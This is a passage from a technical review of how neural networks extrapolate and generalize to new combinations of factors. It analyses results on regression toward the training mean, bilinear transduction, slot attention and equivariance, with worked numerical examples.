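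The evidence for this ranking is weak. MaskGIT scored 59% on new pairings of shape and size and 63% on new pairings of shape and hue, a small gap based on 14 and 18 combinations. The autoencoders in the 2021 study failed at both kinds of pairing, and Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz did not test shape with size. There is much stronger evidence that new pairings are easier when the factors occupy separate pixels. On the same dataset, 3D Shapes, the 2022 autoencoders handled new pairings of floor and wall hue but not of shape and object hue.

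## Predicting values beyond the training range

When an object is larger than any in the training set, networks usually predict a size from that set. Schott and colleagues analysed how far these predictions fall short and whether different networks make the same errors.

### How the predictions go wrong

They used test images with exactly one factor outside its training range and calculated, for that factor,

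r = |prediction − ȳ| / |true value − ȳ|

where ȳ is the factor's mean in training. A correct prediction gives r = 1, and predicting the mean gives r = 0. For the supervised and pretrained networks, r was almost always between 0 and 1. Schott and colleagues conclude that networks move an unfamiliar value towards the training mean instead of extrapolating.

The ratio r alone cannot establish this, because very different predictions all give values from 0 to 1. Suppose the training values run from 0 to 0.7 with a mean of 0.35, and the true value is 1. Predicting the mean gives r = 0, stopping at 0.7 gives r = 0.54, and predicting 0.9, most of the way to the true value, gives r = 0.85.

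The networks also made similar errors. On dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, the predictions of any two networks correlated at 0.57 or higher, even when their architectures differed. Their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower, so predictions tended to fall as the true value rose. CelebGlow was an exception, with weak positive correlations for some networks.

Changing the training length, regularization and depth of a convolutional network did not improve extrapolation on MPI3D. Adding noise, blur, shearing and random erasing to the training images did not significantly raise the average extrapolation score on any of the four datasets.

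### A decent score without extrapolation

The earlier dSprites example showed that a model can have a high R² score without extrapolating. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a factor is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the training set covers values up to 0.7, and the test set covers the rest. The variance over the full range is 1/12 (about 0.083). The table gives the scores of three models that each predict a single value for every test image.

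| Answer to every test image | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, the training mean | 0.2575 | −2.09 |
| 0.7, the largest training value | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.85, the mean of the test values | 0.0075 | 0.91 |

The scores are inflated because the benchmark divides the error by the variance of the full range, which is 11 times the variance of the test values. Dividing by the variance of the test values would give the second model a score of −3 and the third a score of 0.

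The same reasoning gives a baseline for the benchmark's results. The next table compares the best extrapolation score on each dataset with the score of the hypothetical model from the dSprites example, which predicts the largest training value whenever a factor is out of range. Both scores are averages over all factors.

| Dataset | Model that stops at the edge | Best tested model |
|---|---|---|
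| dSprites, rotations below 90 degrees | about 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| MPI3D photographs | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Every tested model did worse than one that predicts the nearest value in the training range whenever the true value lies outside it. A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet had the best score on MPI3D, and no network without pretraining scored above 0.22.

On 3D Shapes, the circular hues could explain much of the shortfall. The withheld hues, 8 and 9, lie between 7 and 0 on the circle, so a model that blended evenly between those two codes would predict 4.7 and 2.3. If it also predicted the value at the edge of the training range for size and orientation, it would score 0.47, which is within the tested models' range of 0.25 to 0.68. Its hue predictions would have a low r and would fall as the true code rose. Blending around the circle can therefore produce both error patterns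 that Schott and colleagues found, even if the model has no general tendency to predict towards the mean.

### What determines a prediction outside the range

Many functions fit the training images equally well, so a model's predictions on other images depend on its architecture and on how gradient descent changes its weights.

A very small linear model shows how this can lead a model to predict the mean. Each image is a row of 64 pixels with one lit pixel, and the model has to predict that pixel's position p. Positions 0 to 44 appear equally often in training. The prediction is wₚ + b, where wₚ is the weight of the lit pixel and b is a constant. The weights and b all start at zero.

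1. Pixels 45 to 63 are never lit in training, so their weights stay at zero. For any of these positions, the model predicts b.
2. An error at position p changes wₚ and b by the same amount, so b always equals the sum of all the weights.
3. To fit the training images, the model needs wₚ = p − b at each of the 45 positions. Adding these up gives b = 990 − 45b, so b = 21.5.

The training mean is 22, so the model predicts almost exactly the mean for every unseen position.

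The model's predictions move to the mean for position, but not for the length of a bar that grows outwards from the centre. A bar longer than any in training lights all the pixels that the longest training bar did, plus some whose weights are still zero, so the prediction stays at the longest length in training.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar tendency in real networks, even though they are deeper and convolutional ones share weights across positions. The researchers trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The outputs approached the constant prediction that would minimize the training loss. For squared error, this constant is the mean of the training targets.

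To explain why predictions for unfamiliar images tend toward a constant, Kang and colleagues examined networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output was dominated by the constant terms added at each layer, which together came close to the best constant answer. The tendency has exceptions, such as images designed to fool a network, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict when it will occur.

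This mechanism does not fully fit the factor datasets. If an unfamiliar size weakened the whole signal, predictions for colour and shape would also move towards their means. But the networks in the 17-method benchmark still predicted the other factors well when one was out of range. Any weakening must therefore mostly affect the features that encode the unfamiliar factor.

### Straight lines in pixel space

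Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied multilayer perceptrons with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero. They proved that the predictions of such a network become linear along any straight path away from the origin. For a direction v and a fixed step h,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥh as t grows

where the slope βᵥ depends on the direction and the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitesimal steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, and the predictions often became linear very close to the training data.

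A network like this can extrapolate only functions that are nearly linear along such paths. It failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. It extrapolated linear functions well when the training data extended from the origin in every direction, but made much larger errors when, for example, one input never varied. Xu and colleagues connect this to missing combinations. If camels appear only in deserts, some directions are absent from the training data, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly along them.

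Moving an image straight away from the origin in pixel space multiplies every pixel value by the same number, which makes the picture brighter but does not enlarge or rotate the object. Enlarging a white square leaves its white pixels unchanged and turns pixels around them white. When a shape rotates, a pixel near its edge can go from black to white and back again.

Even a simple summary of the pixels may not be linear in size. A white square with sides of s pixels contains s² white pixels. A model that estimates side length from the number of white pixels, using a straight line fitted to squares with sides of 10 and 20 pixels, will estimate 36.7 pixels for a square with sides of 30. Linear extrapolation in pixel space can therefore overestimate size, although the networks tested by Schott and colleagues rarely overshot.

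The linear predictions that Xu and colleagues found are compatible with the constant predictions that Kang and colleagues found, because a constant is a straight line with zero slope. The two groups also tested different kinds of inputs. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards from the origin, while Kang and colleagues mostly used images that looked different without being brighter overall.

A different activation function helps if it resembles the function being learned. Networks with a tanh activation extrapolated tanh functions but not other functions. A two-layer network with an activation that squares its input extrapolated a quadratic function, but a four-layer network with the same activation did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. To choose the right network, the designer already has to know roughly what the function looks like outside the training data.

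### Ordered, circular and categorical factors

Size and position are ordered, so a model could in principle predict values beyond the training range by continuing a trend. This does not work for circular factors such as hue and orientation.

A circular factor is better encoded as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle, which removes the jump from 9 back to 0. A model that divided the straight line between the points for hues 7 and 0 into thirds would place hues 8 and 9 within a fifth of a step of their true positions. This is interpolation across a gap, so success would not show that the model can extrapolate size.

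Categories such as shape have no trend for a model to extrapolate, and ordinary classifiers can't learn to name a category that is missing from the training data. This contributed to the failures at c = 0 in the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues.

When an image belongs to a new class, a more realistic goal is for the model to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one gives an average reward of −3.5. A network whose predictions return to the training averages will therefore abstain, since 0 is the higher reward. These networks abstained more often as images became less familiar, while standard classifiers almost never did. The test images still belonged to known classes, so these results don't show whether the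 method works for new ones.

### Predicting from differences

*Learning to Extrapolate* turns extrapolation into a problem of composition. In this 2023 work, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) have the model compare a new input x with a training example x′, called the anchor. It predicts

h(x) = ⟨f(x − x′), g(x′)⟩

The networks f and g each produce a vector, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The method is called bilinear transduction because the prediction is bilinear, meaning linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

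Suppose a model trains on sizes 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the size that results from each anchor and difference, with unseen sizes in bold.

| Anchor | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | **5** |

Size 5 is new, but the model has seen both the anchor 3 and a difference of +2 (between sizes 1 and 3), just not in combination. The method cannot extend to size 6 because no two training sizes differ by 3. In one-dimensional tests, it likewise worked only up to about one training-range width beyond the edge of the range.

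A new combination of anchor and difference could still have any value, so the method needs further assumptions. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that it works under three conditions:

- Coverage: training must include enough combinations of anchors and differences to determine the missing ones.
- Low rank: short vectors f and g must be able to reproduce the correct answer exactly.
- Variety: the true vectors must vary in every dimension within the well-covered part of the training data.

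The simplest case is a table of rank 1, in which every row is a multiple of every other. If the first row is 2 and 6 and the second begins with 5, the missing entry must be 15. The proof extends this to higher ranks and continuous inputs. If the training error is small enough, then

test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

κ is lower when coverage is better, M is the largest possible output, and σ² measures how much the vectors vary. The guarantee can be loose because, even with κ = 1 and M = σ, it allows a test error 65 times the training error.

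The experiments used simulated robots and three-dimensional scans of objects. The next table shows average errors on test values that all lay outside the training range. The fourth column is for an ordinary network that also received an anchor and a difference.

| Task | New at test | Ordinary network | With anchor and difference | Bilinear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to grasp an object | size, position, orientation | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
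| Reach a goal | goal position | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push an object to a goal | goal position | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Strike a ball with a slider | mass of the ball | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Move a ball with a robotic hand | goal position | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Giving the ordinary network the anchor and difference helped little except on the pushing task, so most of the improvement came from the bilinear form. On the reaching task, a linear model did as well as the bilinear method. With the robotic hand, the bilinear method's error was still about four times that of the expert demonstrations.

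The method extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute this to the symmetries of periodic functions, which give them a low rank. But low-degree polynomials also have a low rank. For example, (x′ + d)² = x′² + 2x′d + d², where d is the difference, is a sum of only three products. So low rank is not enough for accurate extrapolation, and the polynomial tests may not have met one of the other conditions.

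The method also requires a representation in which equal changes in a factor give equal differences, and raw pixels do not provide one. Subtracting a small square from a medium one leaves a thin frame, and subtracting the medium square from a large one leaves a frame in different pixels, even if the size increased by the same amount. An encoder could make the two differences equal, but it would have to do so for sizes it had never seen, a problem the oracle experiment left unsolved.

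### Later work on differences

*Compositional Conservatism*, a 2024 paper on learning from recorded behaviour, explicitly treats bilinear transduction as a special case of compositional generalization. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) argues theoretically that bilinear layers have an advantage when a model makes predictions by applying the same rule repeatedly. ReLU networks approximate the rule with different linear maps in different regions, so their errors multiply, whereas a bilinear layer can learn a single rule that holds everywhere. This advantage requires the true rule to be bilinear.

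In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) predicted properties of materials and molecules with bilinear transduction, which uses differences between examples. They withheld the 5% of examples with the highest values, so the correct answers lay outside the training range, as they do for a withheld size. The other methods rarely predicted values above that range. Bilinear transduction had the lowest average error on 10 of 12 properties of solids and all four properties of molecules.

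The improvement varied widely. For the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water, the error was 0.08, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative. For lipophilicity, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the error fell only from 0.75 to 0.70. On one of the two band-gap datasets, an existing network did slightly better.

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots with cameras. A frozen, pretrained vision network encodes the current images and the anchor's images, and the policy subtracts one code from the other. Because not every anchor gives a simple relation between difference and action, a second network learns which anchors lead to accurate predictions. The policy generates actions from random noise, so it can represent several ways to reach a goal without averaging them.

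In five simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 79% of attempts at goals outside the training data. This was 2.63 times the rate of a comparable policy without the method and 1.36 times that of the best alternative designed for extrapolation. In two tasks with real robots, its success rate was an average of 32 percentage points higher than the comparable policy's.

These results are evidence that differences between pretrained image codes can help with extrapolation. However, the policy receives the goal as explicit numbers, such as an object's target position, so it doesn't have to infer the out-of-range goal from an image. The models in the 17-method benchmark, by contrast, had to infer every factor from pixels.

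## Slot models and new combinations of object properties

Many of the networks in the earlier sections compress a whole image into one code. A slot model instead uses several vectors, called slots, each meant to describe one object. This could make new scenes easier to handle, because a model that represents a red cube and a blue sphere separately does not need training images that contain both. But the slot for the red cube is a single vector, and nothing in the design separates "red" from "cube" inside it. Slots might therefore help with new groupings of objects without helping with new combinations of properties.

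### How slot attention works

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the mechanism behind most of the models in this section. Their main model is an autoencoder that learns without labels for the objects:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one region and its position.
2. The model draws K starting slots at random from a single learned normal distribution.
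3. It scores how well each feature matches each slot, and divides every feature among the slots according to the scores.
4. For each slot, it averages the features, weighted by that slot's shares, and a small recurrent network uses the average to update the slot.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, for three rounds in total.
6. A decoder turns each slot into its own picture and a mask that marks where the picture applies. The masked pictures add up to the reconstructed image.

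In step 3, slot j's share of feature i is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

where sᵢⱼ is their matching score and the sum runs over all slots. The shares of each feature add up to 1. If a feature scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot, the first gets 88% of it and the second 12%. One slot can only gain a larger share if others lose some, which Locatello and colleagues call competition. After the first round, a slot may still cover parts of several objects. By the second, the slots have begun to specialize in single objects.

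All slots start from the same distribution and use the same network weights, so any slot can describe any object, and the model can use more slots at test time without new weights.

Locatello and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0% for random grouping and 100% for a perfect match, to measure how well the masks matched the true objects. The model scored 98.8% on CLEVR scenes with at most six objects. When they replaced slot attention with a multilayer perceptron, the score fell to 60.4%. The model did not depend on colour in these scenes, since it scored 98.5% on greyscale versions. It scored 91.3% on coloured dSprites shapes but only 69.4% on white shapes on a black background.

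### Three tests of generalization

Researchers have used "compositional" for three rather different tests of slot models.

| Test | Training scenes | Test scene |
|---|---|---|
| More objects | at most six objects | ten objects |
| New grouping | some with a red square, others with a blue triangle | a red square and a blue triangle |
| New properties within an object | red cubes and blue spheres | a blue cube |

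In the first kind of test, Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then gave it 11 slots and scenes of up to ten. It still separated the objects well, and did better with more than three rounds of attention. In a supervised version that predicts each object's properties, accuracy declined gradually as the number of objects rose from six to ten. The larger scenes contained no new kinds of objects, because CLEVR samples every object's properties in the same way.

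The Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), the colour swap that Johnson and colleagues built into CLEVR in 2017, is a test of the third kind. The system whose accuracy fell from 85% to 51% when cubes and cylinders swapped colour palettes had no slots. But separating the objects perfectly would not solve the problem by itself, because the model would still have to recognize a colour that it had never seen on a cube.

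### One object with a new combination of properties

Montero's group had found that ordinary autoencoders produce the wrong shape when shape and colour are paired in a new way. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, they ran the same kind of test on slot attention. They withheld pill-shaped objects with hues in the upper half of the range on 3D Shapes, and hearts rotated by less than 180 degrees on dSprites. The table gives the squared pixel errors, summed over each image, for the slot model and an ordinary autoencoder.

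| Dataset | Slots, familiar | Slots, withheld | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 1.63 | 9.76 | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| dSprites | 1.50 | 3.06 | 7.10 | 14.20 |

Reconstructions with an error below about 20 on 3D Shapes, or 10 on dSprites, tend to look the same as the originals. The slot model therefore succeeded on 3D Shapes, where the ordinary autoencoder failed badly.

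The researchers nevertheless count dSprites as a partial failure. They report that the model seemed to identify the heart and its rotation but did not draw the heart properly. This seems to conflict with an error of 3.06, which is well below their own threshold. The mistakes may have been small but conspicuous. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 3 is equivalent to three completely wrong pixels out of 4,096, and the notch in a heart covers only a few pixels.

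The notch is also central to their explanation. No other dSprites shape has one, so withholding half of the heart's rotations also removes every image of a notch at those angles. The model has to draw a local detail it has never seen, as well as a new combination.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset from the 12 pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares joined edge to edge. They withheld half of the rotations for four shapes. Every pentomino consists of straight lines and right angles, so the other eight still show these details at the withheld rotations. The researchers also simplified the model to a single slot that separates the shape from the background, because several slots tended to split one pentomino between them.

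| Measure | One slot, familiar | One slot, withheld | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1.11 | 2.15 | 5.30 | 10.55 |
| Accuracy in naming the shape | 97.7% | 49.9% | 49.0% | 25.8% |
| Error in predicting rotation | 0.022 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The one-slot model drew the withheld combinations well, which supports the explanation. But separate networks trained to read shape and rotation from its code did not generalize as well. Their accuracy on shape roughly halved, and their accuracy on rotation was hardly better than with the ordinary autoencoder's code.

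The model could even draw pentominoes that never appeared in training. Its error was 2.47 with one shape withheld and 2.63 with three, but rose to 6.37 with six. A model that combined a code for shape with a code for rotation would have no code for a new shape. This model more likely assembles its drawings from familiar edges and corners, which would also explain why the shape was so hard to read from its code. The good reconstructions are therefore weak evidence that the slot represents shape and rotation separately. The researchers also trained only one model per test, after finding little variation in preliminary runs.

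### A proof for new groupings of objects

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which an autoencoder is guaranteed to handle new groupings of objects. Training has to include every combination of shape, colour, size and position that each object can have, but not every grouping of these objects. The theorem therefore does not cover a blue cube if no training image contains one.

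It assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object, and that the parts of an object share information, so the object cannot be split into independent pieces. The argument has three steps.

Wiedemer and colleagues first prove that each slot contains all the information about one object and none about the others if the decoder also lets each pixel depend on only one slot and the autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly. This step also requires the training region to be convex, which means that any setting halfway between two training settings is in the region.

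Second, the decoder must be additive:

f̂(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φ_K(z_K)

Here zₖ is the vector in slot k, and φₖ is the network that draws it. If φ₁ has learned to draw a red square in images that also contain a green circle, it draws the same square when the other object is a blue triangle, because its input does not include the other slot. The decoder is therefore correct for every grouping of objects that its networks have learned to draw.

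Third, the encoder has to recover the right slots from an image with a new grouping. The first two steps do not guarantee this, because the encoder has trained only on familiar groupings. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore use the decoder to make additional training images:

1. Encode two training images into slots.
2. Create a new set of slots, taking each one at random from either image.
3. Decode this set into an image.
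4. Encode that image again, and penalize any difference from the slots in step 2.

The penalty is called the compositional consistency loss:

L = E‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

where z′ is the recombined set of slots, f̂ is the decoder, ĝ is the encoder and E is the average over many such sets. If this loss and the reconstruction error are both exactly zero, the whole autoencoder generalizes to every new grouping. The order of the argument matters. An encoder trained to invert a decoder that drew new groupings incorrectly would learn the wrong slots for the real images.

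### Why plain slot attention falls short

Slot attention as originally designed does not meet these conditions. Its decoder is not additive because the masks of all slots must add up to 1 at every pixel, so a change in one slot can alter how another slot's picture appears. Its training does not include recombined slots. It also starts from random slots, so encoding the same image twice can give different results, which makes the consistency loss hard to minimize.

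Wiedemer and colleagues corrected these problems one after another. Their images showed two coloured shapes on a black background, and training covered only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. For each model, they used R² to measure how accurately another network could recover the true properties from the slots and how accurately the model reconstructed the image. Every model scored 0.99 on both measures for combinations covered in training.

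| Model | Properties from slots, new groupings | Reconstruction, new groupings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain slot attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Replacing only the decoder with an additive one changed the result from 0.81 to 0.83, which is less than the variation between runs. When tested separately, the additive decoder drew new combinations correctly and the original did not, but it made little difference in the full model because the encoder still gave it the wrong slots. The full model improved substantially only once training included recombined slots.

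These results contradict the idea that dividing an image into slots is enough to generalize to new combinations. But they come from a single simple dataset, and plain slot attention still recovered much of the information. In more complex scenes, mixing slots at random could produce impossible images, such as one with two backgrounds.

### Objects that affect the same pixels

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that each pixel depends on only one object. Wiedemer and colleagues removed all images with overlapping objects from their dataset and acknowledge that the theory cannot adequately describe general scenes. In a photograph, a cup may hide part of a plate and cast a shadow on the table, so the colour of a shadowed table pixel depends on both the table and the cup. The masks that make slot attention's decoder non-additive help it draw one object in front of another.

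Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) replied with a weaker assumption in *Interaction Asymmetry*. Objects may interact, but the parts of one object must interact in more complex ways than different objects do. For example, the front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but a car can cast a shadow on a wall without changing the wall's structure.

They define the complexity of an interaction using derivatives. In the table, a and b are properties of two different objects, g and h are arbitrary smooth functions, and c is a constant.

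| Order | Effect on a pixel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only one object affects it | g(a) |
| 1 | both affect it, and their effects add up | g(a) + h(b) |
| 2 | each can also change the strength of the other's effect | g(a) + h(b) + c·a·b |

Brady and colleagues assume that different objects interact at order n at most, and that no object can be divided into parts that interact only at order n or below. With some further conditions, they prove for n = 0, 1 and 2 that a model can separate the objects and generalize to new groupings. They conjecture that the same strategy works for higher orders. The earlier assumption that each pixel depends on one object corresponds to n = 0.

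The second-order example shows why generalization remains possible. The effect of a small change in a is g′(a) + c·b, which is a straight line in b. If training includes enough values of b to determine that line, the line also gives the effect at values of b that never occurred with this a. The assumed formula therefore allows only one possible image for the new combination.

The theory covers some simple interactions between objects but still excludes occlusion, one of the most common in real scenes. As one object moves in front of another, its position determines whether the hidden object's colour reaches a given pixel. This effect switches between fully on and fully off, which no polynomial can do, so occlusion exceeds every finite order. A completely hidden object also violates the assumption that the image determines every slot.

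In their experiments, Brady and colleagues used a transformer decoder, in which each pixel distributes its attention among the slots. For each pixel, they multiplied the attention weights of every pair of slots and added the sum of these products as a penalty. A pixel that divides its attention equally between two slots has a penalty of 0.25, and one that attends to a single slot has none. A second penalty, also used in variational autoencoders, discouraged the model from storing more information than necessary.

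Brady and colleagues measured how much of the influence on each pixel came from its most influential slot, using CLEVR scenes with up to six objects. This share averaged 54.8% without the penalties and 83.8% with both. Slot attention with its usual type of decoder reached 95.3%, but it could not render the reflections of one object on another, while the penalized transformer could. A high score can therefore result from ignoring real interactions. The experiments covered only familiar kinds of scene, and Brady and colleagues left testing whether such a model generalizes to new groupings for later work.

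### Slots compared with dense features

Neither proof covers a new combination of properties within one object. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests such combinations in scenes with several objects and realistic textures. It compares slots with dense features, the grid of vectors that a vision network usually produces, with one vector for each image patch.

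They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three visual worlds:

| World | Properties of an object | Possible objects | Share used in training (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | 80%, 40%, 20% |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicle shapes, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 | 10%, 5%, 1% |
| MOVi-C | 36 household items, 3 sizes | 108 | 80%, 40%, 20% |

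In each world, Kapl and colleagues withheld 20% of the possible objects and built every test scene from these. Every training set contained 40,000 images, so the hard split has fewer kinds of object but the same amount of data. For Super-CLEVR, they used smaller shares of the objects for training because models handled withheld objects as well as familiar ones at the original settings. In the hard MOVi-C split, the training set uses 20% of the 108 possible objects, or about 22, so at least 14 of the 36 items are missing from training. They write that every property of the test objects occurred in training, which can be true only if none of the missing items appear in the test scenes.

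The dense features came from two pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. DINOv2 produces 256 vectors per image. To obtain slots, Kapl and colleagues trained slot attention to reconstruct each network's features through seven slots, enough for six objects and the background. They then trained a transformer readout with two layers (small) or five (large) to answer questions such as how many objects of a certain kind a scene contains. To compare representations of equal size, they also reduced the dense features to seven vectors with a learned attention layer.

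The next table gives the percentage of correct answers about withheld objects in CLEVRTex, using DINOv2. The readout in the first row received only the question. The one in the last row is an oracle, which received the true properties of every visible object instead of an image code.

| Input | Small, easy | Small, medium | Small, hard | Large, easy | Large, medium | Large, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
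| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Dense, 256 vectors | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Dense, reduced to 7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| Slots, 7 vectors | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| True properties | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the small readout, slots scored 5.6 to 12.3 points higher than the full dense features, with the largest gap on the medium split. With the large readout, the dense features scored 2.9 points higher on the easy split, slots scored 3.0 points higher on the medium split, and the two were nearly equal on the hard split. When the two representations were the same size, slots scored higher in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 17.1 points.

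On the easy split, increasing the number of slots from seven to 11 raised accuracy with the large readout from 82.5% to 85.7%, just above the 85.4% for dense features. Scenes had at most six objects, so it is unclear what the additional slots contributed.

The large gains were also specific to CLEVRTex. With DINOv2 and the small readout, the difference between slots and dense features ranged from −0.3 to 1.6 points in the other two worlds. On MOVi-C, no DINOv2-based version scored above 61%, and about 48% was achievable from the question alone, which left little room for a difference. SigLIP2 gave broadly similar results. With the large readout, its dense features scored higher than its slots on all three Super-CLEVR splits, though by only 0.8 points on the hard one.

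Slots reduce the readout's computation per training step to about a quarter. On the easy Super-CLEVR split, the dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best accuracy with slots, and finished 3.5 points ahead after three times as much. On the hard split, they finished 0.4 points behind. These comparisons do not count the 300,000 steps that Kapl and colleagues used to train slot attention on each dataset. That training also let the slots adapt to the rendered images, which the dense features could not do, so some of the slots' advantage may come from the additional training rather than from the division into objects.

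Slots were especially useful when training images were scarce. On MOVi-C with the large readout, dense features outperformed slots only when trained on all 40,000 images of the easy or medium split. Variety in the training images mattered more than their number, as Uselis and colleagues had found for networks trained from scratch. Nearly every model did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy split as with all 40,000 from the medium split.

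A likely reason for the pattern is that the seven slots already group the image by object, which helps a small readout more than a large one. With dense features, the readout itself has to work out which of 256 patches belong to the same object before it can compare objects. This explanation doesn't require a slot to represent shape, size and material separately, and the hard split gives little reason to think it does. On that split, slots with the large readout scored 90.2% on familiar objects and 55.5% on new ones.

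### When the readout fails with perfect information

The oracle receives the correct shape, size and material of every object, so visual errors should not affect its answers. With the large readout on the hard CLEVRTex split, it answered 99.6% of questions about familiar objects correctly but only 76.2% of those about withheld ones. Accuracy therefore drops by about 23 points even with perfect information about the objects, and a better image code is unlikely to close this gap unless the readout or its training also changes.

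Schott and colleagues gave a readout the true factors, and it did generalize, but it only had to report them. The readout in Kapl and colleagues' benchmark has to find the objects a question refers to, then compare or count them, and it learns to do so from a small selection of objects. An encoder that separates every property may be enough for naming those properties but not for reasoning about them.

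Correlations between the properties could explain the failure. The hard CLEVRTex split trains on about 38 distinct objects, so each of the 24 pairings of size and material occurs with only 1.6 of the eight shapes on average. A readout can often predict the shape from the size and material and still be right about almost every training object, as with the shortcuts described for CLEVR's coloured cubes. Kapl and colleagues did not test whether the oracle's readout did this.

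Making the readout larger had a limited effect. Going from two layers to five raised the oracle's accuracy on the hard split from 70.2% to 76.2%. For slots and dense features, increasing the readout to 10 or 15 layers slightly lowered accuracy on this split. Training on about 77 kinds of object instead of 38, with the same number of images, raised the five-layer oracle's accuracy from 76.2% to 97.5%.

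## What built-in symmetry guarantees and where it stops

A slot model still has to learn from images how each factor changes a picture. For a few factors, the designer knows the effect in advance. For example, moving a shape to the right shifts its pixels to the right, whatever the shape is. A network with this rule built in applies it to every image, including those with combinations missing from training.

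### One correct answer fixes the others

Let g be a transformation of an image, such as a quarter turn, and let g·x be the image x after that transformation. A network f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x)

where ρ(g) is a known change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) changes nothing, so f(g·x) = f(x). Schott and colleagues illustrate the difference with shifts. A network that draws a box around an object should be equivariant, because the box has to move with the object. A network that names the object should be invariant.

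The transformations usually form a group, meaning that applying any two in a row gives another member of the group and that each one can be undone. For example, rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four.

Let y(x) be the correct answer for image x, and suppose that correct answers follow the same rule, so that y(g·x) = ρ(g)y(x). If the network is right about x, then

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x) = ρ(g)y(x) = y(g·x)

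and it is right about g·x too. One correct answer therefore fixes the answer for every image that the group can reach from x. An error spreads in the same way.

For example, a network might report the direction of an arrow as a pair of numbers, with (1, 0) for right and (0, 1) for up. A quarter turn anticlockwise changes (a, b) into (−b, a). Once training has taught the network the first row of this table, the rule supplies the rest:

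| Picture | Output |
|---|---|
| as in training | (1, 0) |
| turned by 90 degrees | (0, 1) |
| turned by 180 degrees | (−1, 0) |
| turned by 270 degrees | (0, −1) |

A designer can make any network h equivariant to quarter turns with the formula

f(x) = ¼ Σ ρ(g)⁻¹ h(g·x)

One way to make a model's output rotate with its input is to run the model on four copies of the image, each rotated by a different multiple of 90 degrees, then rotate each output back and average the results. Rotating the input by 90 degrees first produces the same four copies in a different order, so the average also rotates by 90 degrees. Rotation-equivariant convolutional networks instead build this property into each layer by applying rotated copies of every filter.

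If a dataset has three shapes in four poses, a shape classifier that is invariant to quarter turns needs to train on only three of the 12 combinations, one for each shape.

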